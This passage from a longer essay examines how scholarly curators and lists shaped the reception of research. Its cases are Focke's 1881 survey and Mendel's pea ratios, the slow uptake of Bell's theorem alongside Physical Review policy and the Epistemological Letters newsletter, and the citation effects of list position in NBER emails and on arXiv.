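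Length also seems to have counted against Mendel. According to H. F. Roberts, a historian of plant hybridisation whom Fisher quotes, Focke gave full treatment to Joseph Kölreuter, Carl Friedrich von Gärtner, Max Wichura and A. F. Wiegmann, who had written extensively about hybrids, and to the prize essays of Charles Naudin and Dominique Godron. Mendel's paper was 45 pages long and mostly about one kind of plant. Roberts thought Focke took it for one of many similar reports, because it seemed inconceivable that anyone could find general laws that way.

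### The sentence on page 110

Focke came closest to describing Mendel's discovery in one sentence on page 110. He wrote that Mendel's results were much like those of Thomas Andrew Knight, an Englishman who had crossed peas decades earlier, but that Mendel "believed that he found constant numerical relationships between the types of the crosses" (Fisher's translation). Focke did not say what the relationships were.

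The comparison with Knight makes sense if the question is what hybrids look like. Knight had also seen a uniform first generation followed by a mixture of the parents' traits, and Gliboff lists several other breeders in England, France and Italy who saw the same. By that standard, Mendel had repeated an old result with more plants. His work looks new only to someone who asks why the traits return and in what proportions.

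Zirkle (1951), in *Gregor Mendel & his Precursors*, calls the remark "rather supercilious". Fisher is harsher, saying that Focke "had not troubled to understand the work he was summarizing". Focke's next sentence supports Fisher's criticism. In it, Focke states that pea seeds from a cross generally keep exactly the colour that belongs to the mother plant. This is true of the seed coat, which grows from the mother's tissue. But Mendel had shown that the colour of the seed inside follows the dominant trait, whichever plant is the mother. Much of Mendel's best evidence came from such seeds, and Focke seems to have missed it.

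The word "believed" is easier to defend. As far as Focke knew, nobody had repeated the experiments, and he warned readers that he could not vouch for every report in the book. Still, he could have printed the ratio even if he doubted it. Mendel had complained about this kind of vagueness in other people's work. In a letter translated in *Birth of Genetics*, he objected that statements that some hybrids looked more like the mother and others more like the father were "too general, too vague" to judge by.

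An experiment from 1897 suggests how the missing 3 to 1 ratio might have helped researchers. Georg von Guaita crossed ordinary white mice with Japanese waltzing mice, which have a defect that makes them run in circles. None of the hybrids waltzed. In the next generation he counted 36 normal mice and 8 waltzers, which Gliboff gives as 4.5 to 1. Someone who had never heard of the 3 to 1 ratio would see no obvious connection with peas. But among 44 mice that ratio predicts 33 normal mice and 11 waltzers, and chance typically shifts the count by about three, so von Guaita's result is consistent with Mendel's theory.

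The British zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, who attacked the new Mendelian theory in 1902, described Mendel's work far better than Focke had. While preparing his criticism, he wrote to one of the theory's supporters to ask what the different pea colours looked like. According to Gliboff, he gave a fair and even favourable account of Mendel's findings before arguing that they did not apply generally. Because Weldon specified which results he thought the theory could not explain, Mendel's supporters could investigate them.

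### Darwin's uncut pages

Charles Darwin got a copy of Focke's book in November 1880, shortly before the date on its title page. That same month, the biologist George Romanes asked him to read a draft article on hybridism for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and to suggest the most important works on the subject. Sclater found that Darwin lent Romanes the book instead of drawing up a list, saying it would "aid you much better than I can". Mendel's name then appeared in the encyclopedia.

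Books then often came with the edges of their pages still joined, and pages 108 to 110 of Darwin's copy, which contain the passage about the peas, remain uncut. Nobody had read that passage in his copy, so if Romanes took Mendel's name from this book, he must have found it on another page. Mendel thus entered a leading reference work because Darwin had passed Romanes a survey, although neither of them had looked at Mendel's main result. Fairbanks thinks the uncut pages also explain a persistent rumour, for which there is no credible evidence, that Darwin owned an unread offprint of Mendel's paper.

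Darwin might not have seen the importance of Mendel's work anyway. He also owned an 1869 book by the botanist Hermann Hoffmann that mentions Mendel. Darwin habitually wrote notes beside passages that interested him, and he annotated other parts of Hoffmann's book but not the references to Mendel. Hoffmann himself had not noticed anything special in Mendel's work.

### How the rediscoverers found the paper

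In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries in Amsterdam, Carl Correns in Tübingen and Erich Tschermak in Vienna, reported crosses that agreed with Mendel's and cited his paper. According to *Johann Gregor Mendel*, all three took pains to show that they had read Mendel's paper only after doing their own experiments. They had a motive to say so, since anyone who had read it earlier could hardly claim an independent discovery, so it is hard to establish who learned what from whom.

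Mielewczik and colleagues write that more than one of Mendel's three rediscoverers found him through Focke. Correns knew of only one text that had cited Mendel's paper before 1900, presumably Focke's. Gliboff names a second route, a bibliography by the American horticulturist Liberty Hyde Bailey. De Vries later told Bailey that he had found Mendel there. But Bailey had apparently copied the reference from Focke without seeing the paper, so this route would also lead back to Focke.

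One of de Vries's former students gave a different account, saying that Martinus Beijerinck, a colleague in Delft, had sent de Vries an old offprint of Mendel's paper in 1900. De Vries may also have come across Mendel's name much earlier. He cited Focke's book several times in a work of 1889, and in 1886 he had crossed two species of bean that Mendel had also crossed. Focke mentions Mendel's results for that cross on page 111. De Vries may well have looked them up, though there is no proof.

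Focke's entry summarized Mendel's paper poorly but was still useful as a reference. By the late 1890s a few botanists were counting the offspring of their own crosses and finding about three of one kind to one of the other. Fisher thought the entry's phrase about constant numerical relationships too weary to arouse anyone's curiosity, but it would have meant a great deal to these botanists. The book's arrangement by plant also helped, because anyone looking for earlier crosses of peas would look under peas. The Royal Society's catalogue of scientific papers had listed Mendel's title too, but Sclater notes that it gave no hint of the paper's contents.

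Focke's entry kept Mendel's paper findable but hid its importance. A stricter editor might have left out a claim he couldn't check, made by a little-known author about a plant others had already studied. Focke included nearly everything, even things he hadn't understood. Mielewczik and colleagues suggest that he may have got the reference from a critic, Johann Nepomuk Bayer, who had fundamentally disputed Mendel's idea of dominance.

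### Was there a breakthrough to miss?

Some historians doubt the assumption behind this account, that a careful reader in 1881 should have recognised a great discovery. In a 1979 article titled "Mendel No Mendelian?", Robert Olby argued that Mendel was studying hybrids and the origin of species, as his contemporaries were, and was not trying to found a science of heredity. In the same year the sociologist Augustine Brannigan argued that readers before 1900 had understood Mendel's paper reasonably well as an ordinary contribution to research on hybrids. In Brannigan's view, the paper became a lost discovery when Correns saw that de Vries had published first and pointed out that Mendel had been ahead of them both.

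Gliboff adds a scientific reason for the lack of excitement: too many known results disagreed with Mendel's. Wichura's willow hybrids bred true. One researcher found that young rats always took after the wild parent, while another found that they always took after the father. Wilhelm Rimpau, who crossed many cereal varieties, sometimes saw Mendel's pattern, but not often enough to call it a rule. Mendel himself reported that when he crossed white-flowered beans with purple-red ones, the later generations had flowers in a range of shades. A compiler who knew these results had good grounds for treating the peas as a special case.

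The argument explains why Focke was not impressed, but it doesn't excuse his summary. If the field was struggling with a mass of contradictory results, a precise ratio with an explanation was worth reporting, even as a curiosity. Mendel had also suggested in the paper how to extend his theory to the awkward cases, for example by assuming that several factors affect the colour of a bean flower. According to Gliboff, this is largely what the rediscoverers needed from him, because they already had the ratios from their own crosses. Mendel gave them a reason to start from the simple cases and work outwards to the exceptions.

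Brannigan's account has a similar difficulty. Focke was mistaken about seed colour, whatever Mendel was trying to do. A reader can also see from the ratios and the algebra that Mendel claimed more than Knight had, whether or not he thought he was founding a science.

### Nägeli and the hawkweeds

Carl von Nägeli, a leading botanist who corresponded with Mendel from 1867 to 1873, was the person best placed to help him. Fisher suspected Nägeli of trying to discourage Mendel, citing a December 1865 paper in which Nägeli advised hybridisers to use Gärtner's and Kölreuter's results and not to start again. But Nägeli probably did not have Mendel in mind, because Mendel's paper was not yet in print and Nägeli's first letter to him dates from February 1867.

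Nägeli's later silence is harder to explain. He first wrote to Darwin five weeks after he first wrote to Mendel, and he discussed hawkweeds with both of them. Fairbanks finds no sign that he told Darwin about Mendel's work, although most of Nägeli's letters to Darwin have been lost.

In the traditional story, Nägeli also led Mendel astray by getting him to work on hawkweeds, whose hybrids bred true and seemed to refute his theory. (Botanists later learned that many hawkweeds form seeds without fertilisation.) Fairbanks and *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics* (2016) both reject this story. Mendel's 1866 paper had already described hybrids that breed true, and he expected hawkweeds to be among them.

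Other botanists knew only what Mendel published, and his two papers on hybrids described one plant that followed his rule, the pea, and another that didn't, the hawkweed. He had also finished experiments on stocks, maize and four o'clocks, and in July 1870 he told Nägeli in a private letter that their hybrids behaved just like those of peas. A sceptic would have wanted this confirmation, but he didn't publish it. He had become abbot of his monastery in 1868, and after 1873 he did little more research on hybrids.

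### How much of the delay was Focke's doing

Fisher suggested that Mendel's contemporaries may have missed the discovery because they relied too much on comprehensive surveys. But Focke's survey came out in late 1880, so it cannot explain the first 14 of the 34 years between Mendel's 1866 paper and its rediscovery in 1900. Fisher also doubted that many biologists of the time would have appreciated the paper if they had read it.

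Correns provides the best evidence about the remaining years. Gliboff cites research indicating that he read Mendel's original paper as early as 1896, but its ratios and explanation apparently meant little to him until his own experiments gave the same result. If the paper did not convince one of the few people in Europe equipped to use it, a better paragraph in Focke probably would not have done so either. Correns is only one reader, though, and others might have been quicker. Rimpau was crossing cereals by 1891 and de Vries was crossing beans in 1886, and either could have recognised a 3 to 1 ratio in his own plants if he had known to look for one.

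A clear summary by Focke might therefore have brought the rediscovery forward by a few years, at a generous guess five, or about a seventh of the delay. More of the delay came from the contradictory results, Mendel's failure to publish his confirmations and Nägeli's lack of interest.

The benefit of Focke's entry was also limited. De Vries and Correns had their own results and would probably have published them around 1900 without the reference. Mendel would then have received credit later or not at all, and geneticists would have had to work out for themselves the programme he left for dealing with the exceptions.

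## Quantum foundations: a reluctant journal and an open newsletter, 1964 to 1984

In 1964 the physicist John Bell, who worked at CERN in Geneva, showed that experiments could settle a question about quantum mechanics that most physicists had left to philosophers. Almost nobody noticed for five years, and for another decade many physicists thought the subject slightly disreputable. It is only partly true, as a popular account has it, that the leading American journal, *Physical Review*, shut such work out under its editor Samuel Goudsmit and that a small Swiss newsletter called *Epistemological Letters* kept it alive. Goudsmit's journals published several of the decisive papers, and some of the people who overlooked Bell's result were critics of quantum mechanics who should have welcomed it.

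### What Bell proved

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of a result. Albert Einstein thought the theory was therefore incomplete, and that particles have further properties, now called hidden variables, which fix each result in advance. Some pairs of photons (particles of light) from a single atom seem to support him. If the two photons reach polarising filters set at the same angle, either both pass or neither does, even when the filters are far apart. The simplest explanation is that the photons left the atom with matching hidden variables. Such variables are local if the result for one photon does not depend on what anyone does to the other, distant photon.

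Bell proved that no theory with local hidden variables can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Experimenters use a version from a 1969 paper by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, which physicists call CHSH after their initials. Each experimenter chooses between two filter angles and writes down +1 if the photon passes and −1 if it doesn't. If the photons carry instructions, every pair has a definite answer for every angle: a and a′ for the photon on the left, b and b′ for the one on the right. Now consider this sum:

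ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

If b and b′ are equal, the second bracket is zero, and if they are opposite, the first is zero. The remaining bracket is 2 or −2, so the sum is 2 or −2 for every pair of photons, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2.

Experimenters can set each filter to only one angle at a time, so each pair yields only one of the four products. But if the choice of angles is independent of the photons' instructions, the pairs measured at each setting are a fair sample of all pairs, and the experimenters can combine the four averages.

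According to quantum mechanics, the average product is the cosine of twice the angle between the filters. If the filters are 22.5° apart in the first three combinations and 67.5° apart in the fourth, the first three averages are 0.707 and the fourth is −0.707. Since the fourth is subtracted, the total is 4 × 0.707, or about 2.83, which no set of instructions can produce. Two physicists at Berkeley had come close to doing the right experiment in 1967, but they measured only at 0° and 90°, where local hidden variables and quantum mechanics can agree (Freire, 2006, *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*).

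### Five quiet years

Bell's paper appeared in a new journal called *Physics*, whose editors saw themselves as curators. They wrote that there was far more good physics than anyone could read, and promised a selection of papers "worth the attention of all physicists". Their choice of Bell's paper had little effect. Murgueitio Ramírez writes in *On how Epistemological Letters changed the foundations of quantum mechanics* that nobody but Bell cited it in the next three years, while every other paper in the issue received at least two citations. The journal closed in 1968. According to Physics World's *John Bell and the most obscure journal in physics*, Clauser, then a graduate student, came across the paper in 1967 because the journal's unusual title caught his eye.

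Bell had also written a companion paper showing that a famous proof against hidden variables rested on an unreasonable assumption. It came out two years late, in 1966. According to APS Physics, the delay came from a misfiled manuscript and unreturned mail, not from a hostile editor.

The physicists most likely to be interested in Bell's theorem were as slow as the rest to take it up. David Bohm's 1952 hidden-variable theory had inspired Bell's work, but Bohm responded to the companion paper, which cites the theorem, by helping to build another hidden-variable theory. In July 1969 he and a colleague held a meeting in Cambridge on alternatives to quantum theory, and Freire found that none of the speakers cited Bell. Louis de Broglie, the other main supporter of hidden variables, reacted only in the 1970s, when experiments were already under way, and he still did not grasp what they could test.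 Both men shared Bell's doubts about quantum mechanics, but they were looking for a better theory, whereas he had proved something about every theory of a certain kind.

### A question left to philosophers

Most physicists accepted a view they associated with Niels Bohr and Copenhagen. *How can it be like that?* (2023), a review of Freire's book *The Quantum Dissidents*, quotes Bohr's remark that "there is no quantum world", only an abstract description. Someone who believes this has no reason to ask what photons are like before anyone measures them. An influential textbook of the time placed the dispute over hidden variables in the philosophy of science, because it seemed that no experiment could decide it.

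Léon Rosenfeld, one of Bohr's closest collaborators, defended this view energetically. On 2 December 1966 he wrote to Bell that hunting for hidden parameters was "a waste of your talent", and that he did not know whether Bell should be glad or sorry. *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (Freire, 2022) quotes the letter as typical of opinion at the time. Rosenfeld also clashed in the 1960s with the Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner over measurement in quantum mechanics. Wigner told a colleague that he was worried less about himself than about much younger people whose careers such attacks might hurt. One of them was his former student Shimony.

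In Freire's two articles, Rosenfeld exerts his influence through letters and published opinions, and there is no example of him turning down a manuscript as a journal's referee. This difference matters because Bell could ignore Rosenfeld's opinion, since he had a secure job at CERN and a reputation in particle physics.

Clauser later recalled that several famous professors at Columbia had warned him that questioning the foundations of quantum mechanics would ruin his career. When he asked one of them about testing Bell's theorem, the professor replied that no decent experimentalist would go to the trouble. Clauser's *Early History of Bell's Theorem Theory and Experiment* describes the doubters as a "subculture" that only came "out of the closet" in 1976. He carried out the first test of the theorem at Berkeley with Stuart Freedman, but afterwards could not get a faculty job.

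Much of this comes from recollections decades later, but some letters from the time support it. In August 1972 Shimony told Clauser that a department head in San Jose had written to another physicist asking whether Clauser's work was "real physics". Reviewers rejected Edward Fry's first grant application, for a similar test in Texas, because they thought it was a waste of money. Fry got around this by applying elsewhere with a letter from Wigner and presenting the test as one of many uses for a new technique.

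Besides stigma, physicists in the field faced a slump in American physics. Murgueitio Ramírez cites a figure of 1,053 applicants for 53 jobs in 1971. Not everyone had Clauser's experience. Holt, who did a rival experiment at Harvard for his doctorate, remembered a lack of interest but no hostility. Another historian asked several participants whether the work had hurt their standing, funding or job prospects, and each said no. Freire rejects that conclusion, mainly because of what happened to Clauser.

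Another explanation, which involves no gatekeeper, is that many physicists of Clauser's generation may have ignored the question of what quantum mechanics meant because nobody had taught it to them. Murgueitio Ramírez describes research by David Kaiser, the historian who wrote *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, on lecture notes from American quantum mechanics courses in the 1950s. Courses with about 13 students contained five times as much material on interpretation as those with about 40. Physics departments had grown quickly after the war, and professors with large classes had no time to mark essays on what the theory meant.

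### What Goudsmit asked for

The evidence for Goudsmit's policy comes from Clauser. In 2002 he recalled that Goudsmit, who edited *Physical Review* from 1958 to 1974, had sent out a policy statement about papers on the foundations of quantum mechanics. It recommended rejecting them unless they were mathematical and made new quantitative predictions for experiments. Murgueitio Ramírez repeats this recollection but cites no copy of the statement and gives no year for it. Others have made stronger claims. *Quantum entanglement* (2015) says Goudsmit "formally" forbade debate on the subject. It also credits Clauser and Shimony with starting the newsletter, which a Swiss philosopher actually ran.

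Even if Clauser remembered the statement correctly, Bell's theorem met its requirements. The CHSH paper contained a mathematical result and a number to test in the laboratory. *Physical Review Letters*, the sister journal for short papers, published it in 1969 and Freedman and Clauser's experiment in 1972. In 1967 the journal had already published the Harvard physicist Costas Papaliolios's test of Bohm's newer theory. The referee wanted that paper published only if Papaliolios discussed how to improve the experiment and planned to continue.

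*Physical Review* itself accepted a more philosophical paper. In *Experimental Consequences of Objective Local Theories*, Clauser and Horne (1973) argued that the experiments counted against a much wider class of theories than those with hidden variables in the original sense. The journal published a revised version in 1974. The referee, who Clauser presumed was Bell, "sounded a little hurt" that the paper had overlooked some of Bell's remarks, so Clauser and Horne rewrote it from scratch to give Bell credit.

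The policy would have excluded papers that interpreted quantum mechanics without predicting anything new. Murgueitio Ramírez thinks it would probably have kept out Einstein's 1935 paper on the subject, which *Physical Review* had published. Such a rule can exclude valuable work. In 1966 the German physicist H. Dieter Zeh wrote a paper that treated measuring instruments as quantum systems like any other. Several journals rejected it, usually commenting that quantum theory does not apply to macroscopic objects, the assumption Zeh was questioning. A revised version appeared in 1970, and physicists now regard it as the start of research on decoherence, the process that makes large objects appear to follow classical physics.

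But editors had some reason to be careful. Much of the writing on interpretation was confused, and even a sympathetic expert could get Bell's theorem wrong. Apart from Bell's own work, Freire found only two papers that cited the theorem before the CHSH authors took it up, and both misunderstood it. By demanding a testable prediction, an editor can screen out weak papers without understanding the author's framework, but this will also exclude some good ones. The rejected manuscripts would show how often that happened. Unlike experiments on reviewers, recollections can't separate prejudice from fair criticism.

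Philip Pearle's experience suggests that the prejudice was real but did not always decide whether a paper was accepted. In the 1970s, Pearle submitted a paper to *Physical Review D* that proposed a change to the basic equation of quantum mechanics. Pearle (1997) recalls in *Tales and Tails and Stuff and Nonsense* that the referee telephoned to say he liked the paper but did not want to put any criticism in his report, in case the editors used it as an excuse to reject the paper. The journal accepted it. Pearle adds that the prejudice faded for a while and came back around 1990, along with special rules that required speculative papers to have experimental consequences. This makes Clauser's account of an earlier rule more believable, though Clauser may have mixed up the two periods.

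Authors in other areas of physics distrusted the journals too. In Physics Today in May 1969, Goudsmit joked about the widespread belief that his office kept a secret file of each author's enemies and chose referees from it. Five years later, a reader complained in Physics Today's *Referee policies for Physical Review Letters* that the choice of referees was a "black box". Physicists could also argue about interpretation in public. In April 1971, Physics Today carried a debate on the idea that every measurement splits the world in two or more. One contributor thought the idea less respectable than Ptolemy's epicycles.

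### The newsletter from Bienne

*Epistemological Letters* began in November 1973 in Bienne, a small Swiss city less than two hours from CERN. Its publisher was the Institut de la Méthode, which admirers of the philosopher Ferdinand Gonseth had set up to encourage discussion between science and philosophy. François Bonsack, the institute's secretary, edited it with informal help from Shimony throughout. They called it a "written symposium". Typists prepared the text, equations were often added by hand, and the institute mimeographed the pages and posted them to a list of recipients. To save paper, a new article might start near the bottom of a page.

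About 180 people received *Epistemological Letters*, according to Information Philosopher. The policy on the back cover of every issue, reproduced by the University of Notre Dame, described it as a place for the "confrontation and ripening of ideas before publishing in some adequate journal", rather than a scientific journal in the ordinary sense. There was no regular refereeing. Murgueitio Ramírez counts more than 70 original contributions and more than 120 responses over 36 issues. Bonsack numbered them so that readers could follow each argument, with 5.0 for the fifth original paper and 5.3 for the third response to it.

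A newsletter could also carry news that journals did not. Holt's results at Harvard had disagreed with quantum mechanics, and he and his supervisor, Francis Pipkin, suspected an error they could not find. They circulated a preprint but never published the result. The contents page of the first issue of Epistemological Letters, *Hidden Variables and Quantum Uncertainty* (1973), lists a postscript by Horne and Shimony headed "New experiments: Disagreement with Quantum Mechanics?", presumably about this result. In May 1976 readers learned from the newsletter that two new experiments, neither yet in print, agreed with quantum mechanics.

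Bonsack selected and judged far less than Berzelius had, and mostly let people speak for themselves. This was fortunate, because he initially doubted that Bell's theorem was conclusive, and a digest editor with the same doubts might have passed them on to every reader. Bonsack printed objections to the theorem from de Broglie's circle and invited Bell to reply, which Bell did in November 1975. In the newsletter's last year, Bonsack wrote that the discussion had changed his mind.

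### Local beables

The most important exchange began in 1976, when the newsletter printed Bell's "The Theory of Local Beables". Physicists usually speak of observables, which are quantities someone can measure. Bell's "beables" are whatever exists according to a theory, whether or not anyone observes it, and a beable is local if it belongs to a particular region of space and time. This let him define locality more clearly than before. Roughly, once you know everything relevant in an event's past, learning what happened somewhere too far away to affect it should not change your predictions about it.

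Shimony, Horne and Clauser objected that Bell had assumed, without justification, that the experimenters' choice of angles was independent of the hidden variables. The argument for the bound of 2 requires this assumption, but it does not follow from locality. Something in the shared past of the experimenters and the photons might have influenced both the choices and the hidden variables, and the pairs measured at each setting would then not be a fair sample. The three thought this unlikely and accepted the assumption as a reasonable rule of scientific method.

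Bell defended his assumption in 1977, and in 1978 Shimony replied that the two sides now largely agreed. Murgueitio Ramírez counts sixteen responses to Bell's paper over five years. Physicists later investigated the question they raised, now known as the freedom-of-choice loophole, experimentally. In a 2018 experiment, they used light from two distant quasars to choose the measurement settings. The light had travelled for 7.78 billion years from one quasar and 12.21 billion from the other, so any common cause would have had to act before the more recent light was emitted.

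Each side in this exchange understood the other well enough to identify the exact step where they disagreed. Having no referees helped, because the authors could reply to one another within months. But they were also friends and former collaborators who could have argued by letter, and Bell's paper had already circulated as a CERN preprint.

### Did the newsletter keep the subject alive?

The main early results on Bell's theorem appeared in ordinary journals, including the CHSH paper, Clauser and Horne's paper and the successful experiments with visible light. Some of the discussion appeared only in the newsletter, but Clauser overstated this when he wrote that much of the important early work appeared only in this "underground" newspaper. Murgueitio Ramírez, who admires the newsletter and helped to digitise it, found that authors rarely used it to try out a paper before sending it to a journal.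 More often, they sent in work that a journal had already received or accepted.

The community was also older than the newsletter. Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt had joined forces in 1969. A 1970 summer school on the foundations of quantum mechanics in Varenna, Italy, drew 84 participants, and Freedman and Clauser had their result in 1972. The newsletter's first mailing list already included most of the leading people in the field.

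Murgueitio Ramírez argues that the newsletter spread interest to philosophers. Arthur Fine joined the mailing list with the second issue and first discussed Bell's paper in print in 1974. But Fine had already published on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, which is presumably why the editors added him, and he may have largely finished the 1974 article before he saw the newsletter. This is another example of the selection effect, in which a curator gets credit for an interest that was already there.

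The journal *Foundations of Physics*, which opened in 1970, offers a partial comparison. It welcomed "disciplined speculations", so its authors did not have to get past anyone like Goudsmit. Yet it published its first article on Bell's inequality only in 1973, and by 1976 just nine of its papers, fewer than 4%, had cited Bell's theorem. Being willing to accept such papers was evidently not enough to get people to write them. *Epistemological Letters* may have done better because it concentrated on one subject and invited replies, but it was also mailed to people who already cared about that subject.

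It does not seem to have reached far beyond them. Reinhold Bertlmann began working with Bell at CERN in the late 1970s, when the newsletter had been running for several years. In *Bell's Universe*, Bertlmann (2016) recalls that nobody there could explain Bell's work on quantum mechanics to him. The standard answer was that Bell had discovered some relation and quantum mechanics had turned out to be all right.

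Citations of Bell's 1964 paper followed a similar pattern. Freire counted more than 2,000 by June 2005, of which only 144 dated from 1982 or earlier. The average was about 8 a year up to 1982 and more than 80 a year afterwards. Murgueitio Ramírez sees a clear upward trend during the newsletter's lifetime, but the experiments were also attracting attention in those years.

The most striking experiments came from Alain Aspect's group near Paris, which published three of them in *Physical Review Letters* in 1981 and 1982. In one, the group measured the CHSH sum at 2.697 ± 0.015, far above the limit of 2 and almost exactly what quantum mechanics predicted for that apparatus. In another, the group switched the photons between filters at different angles while the photons were in flight. The three papers collected 52 citations in 1983, 83 in 1984 and 95 in 1985. Aspect had learned about the subject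 in 1974 from a colleague who handed him a stack of Bell's papers. When he went to see Bell, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent job. He did, so he could spend years on an experiment that might have ended the career of someone in Clauser's position.

The subject would therefore probably have survived without *Epistemological Letters*, though the arguments would have been slower and perhaps less careful. The newsletter was also a poor archive. Later authors seldom cited it, and few libraries had it. Murgueitio Ramírez believed that no American library had a complete set before he and his colleague Don Howard digitised one, mostly from copies in Howard's basement. But Freire had found a complete set in Pittsburgh, a gift from Shimony.

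Bonsack closed the newsletter in October 1984 because, he wrote, almost everything had been said. *On the Paradoxical Book of Bell*, whose author entered the field in the late 1980s, reports that it was still hard then to publish on the foundations of quantum mechanics outside fringe journals. Even so, two American groups began a new round of Bell experiments in 1988 with a better source of photon pairs, and both published their results in *Physical Review Letters*.

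## The NBER weekly email: what list position alone does to citations

Every Monday the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until September 2015 the order of the list was close to random, which makes it useful for studying what curators do, even though nobody curated it. Because papers reached the top by chance, there is little room for the selection effect that is possible with Berzelius, Focke and Bonsack, who chose what they printed.

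Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2015), in *It's Good to be First*, found that the paper listed first in the NBER's weekly email got about a third more page views and about a quarter more citations than the rest. The page-view result is solid, but the citation result is much less certain.

### How a paper reached the top

NBER staff checked that each new paper's authors had disclosed their funding, had not published the paper elsewhere and made no policy recommendations. Once a paper passed, a database gave it the next free number, and Monday's email listed the week's papers in numerical order. Each email listed about 20 papers on average, and the number ranged from 7 to 45.

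An author who wanted first place would have had to predict how long these checks would take on their own paper and everyone else's. The employee who compiled the list said that no author had ever asked her about the order. An author might still have gained a higher position by sending in a revised file after the paper had its number, because this could delay the announcement to a later week, when the paper's older, lower number would put it near the top. Delayed papers did come higher on average. But delay had no clear relation to citations, and position was unrelated to the traits that do predict citations, such as having a famous co-author.

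To measure the effect, Feenberg and colleagues used this regression:

ln(VIEWᵢₜ) = α + β·RANKᵢₜ + Xᵢₜδ + ρₜ + εᵢₜ

VIEW is the number of page views, downloads or citations of paper i, which appeared in week t. The regression uses the logarithm of VIEW plus one, because some counts are zero. In the main version, RANK is 1 for the first paper on the list and 0 for all the others, so β is the advantage of coming first. The controls in X are the number of authors, how many NBER papers the most prolific of them had already written, whether any of them was a "star" with an earlier paper in the top 5% for citations, the paper's subjects, the weekday of submission and the length of the delay. ρ is a separate constant for each week, so the regression only compares papers in the same email. ε is the variation left unexplained.

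### What first place was worth

Being listed first brought a paper 33% more page views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. These percentages are the usual approximations for a regression in logarithms, and the exact conversions are a little higher (31% for citations).

The average paper in the citation sample had about 14 citations by the end of 2014. For a paper like that, being listed first meant roughly four more. Most papers would gain less, because a few heavily cited ones pull up the average. A paper that would otherwise have had five citations could expect one or two extra. Having a star co-author was worth about twice as much as being listed first.

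Each place further down the list reduced a paper's page views by about 1% and its downloads by slightly less. By that estimate, the 19th paper got around a sixth fewer views than the second. But the last paper got 10% more views and 17% more downloads than the others on average. Feenberg and colleagues found no clear effect on citations from any position except the first.

In the 2017 published version, Feenberg and colleagues suggest that many subscribers skim, looking at the first paper or two before a new email or a colleague at the door interrupts them. The first-place effect on page views was larger for lists of more than 20 papers and smaller in July and August, when academics are less busy. Both differences fit this explanation, though the samples are too small to be sure. Expertise did little to reduce the effect, as first place still brought 26% more page views among subscribers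 with university addresses.

### How far to trust the citation figure

The 95% confidence interval for the citation estimate runs from about 1% to 69%, so the true gain for a paper with 14 citations could be anywhere from almost none to nearly ten citations. Estimates that barely reach statistical significance, as this one does, also tend to be too high.

Feenberg and colleagues ran several checks for hidden differences in quality. One compared first-place papers only with papers submitted on the same day, and another compared them only with second-place papers. The citation gain looked at least as large in both, but with fewer than 200 papers in each comparison, neither result was statistically significant. Their best check controlled for visits to a paper's page that did not come from the email, since these should reflect how interesting the paper is. The first-place gain then fell to 27%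 for page views and 20% for downloads, but remained significant. They didn't have data on these visits for the papers in the citation sample.

They also divided each list into quarters. Papers in the top quarter, which includes first place, had slightly fewer citations than papers in the other three. The differences could easily be chance, but if position strongly affected citations, one would expect at least a hint of it here.

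Two other limits make the true effect hard to estimate. About half the subscribers received only papers on subjects they had chosen, so the paper at the top of their list was often not the one at the top of the full list. This probably makes the estimate too low. The papers had also been collecting citations for only one to three years, and economics papers go on collecting them for much longer, so nobody can tell from these data whether the gap later grew or closed.

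Some of the extra citations may also have come from other papers' share, and the regression cannot detect this. If all of them came from the other 19 papers on the list, each of those would lose only about 1% of its citations.

The four economists' conclusion in a VoxEU article that dissemination powerfully shapes visibility and citations seems too strong for citations. Only one paper in twenty comes first, so even if the 27% is right, the bonus for first place makes up about 1% of all citations to NBER papers. A gain of four citations is also small compared with the standard deviation between papers, which is 27 citations. But the NBER's list includes every paper, and most of its authors are already well connected, so these figures can't be used to estimate the effect of leaving a paper out or finding an unknown author.

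### arXiv, where authors aim for the top

Astronomers had noticed a similar pattern on arXiv a few years earlier, but authors there know how the list is ordered and time their submissions accordingly. arXiv announces new papers every weekday, roughly in order of receipt. Papers that arrive after 16:00 US Eastern time go into the next day's list, so authors can come first by submitting just after 16:00. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that arXiv received five times as many astrophysics papers in the first ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the first half hour.

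The study covered 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004, which had 3.5 to 6.5 years to collect citations. Papers submitted in the first ten minutes after the deadline had a median of 20 citations, against 9 for those submitted more than half an hour after it. Authors evidently have some idea which of their papers are good and take more trouble over them. They aren't always right, since about a tenth of the early papers that reached first place had at most one citation.

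To isolate the effect of position, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that came first by accident. A paper submitted hours after the deadline could still top the list on a quiet day, or if arXiv removed an earlier submission. The median citation count was 83% higher for first-place papers overall than for papers well down the list, and 44% higher for the accidental ones. The list position lasted one day and was not recorded in the archive, but the difference in citations was still there years later. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that a few extra readers lead to a few early citations, which lead other authors to the paper.

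Accidental first place on arXiv is slightly less random than a place on the NBER's list. Afternoon on the American east coast is the middle of the night in much of Asia, so Asian papers tended to land in the middle of the list. They also collected about 30% fewer citations than European and North American papers. Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, therefore compared papers from the same continent. In theoretical high-energy physics, European papers that came first by accident still had a median of 12 citations, against 8 for those in the middle of the list. For North American papers, the medians were 12 and 11. In high-energy phenomenology, which is closer to experiment, the gap was large on both continents.

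The same paper reports that papers at the end of the list also do well. In phenomenology, papers that came last without a last-minute submission had a median of 12 citations, twice the figure for the middle. Some readers may speed up halfway down and pay attention again near the end. Others used a page that showed each day's papers in reverse, so they saw the last paper first. About a fifth of high-energy physicists who read the lists on the web used this page, compared with some 85% of computer scientists.

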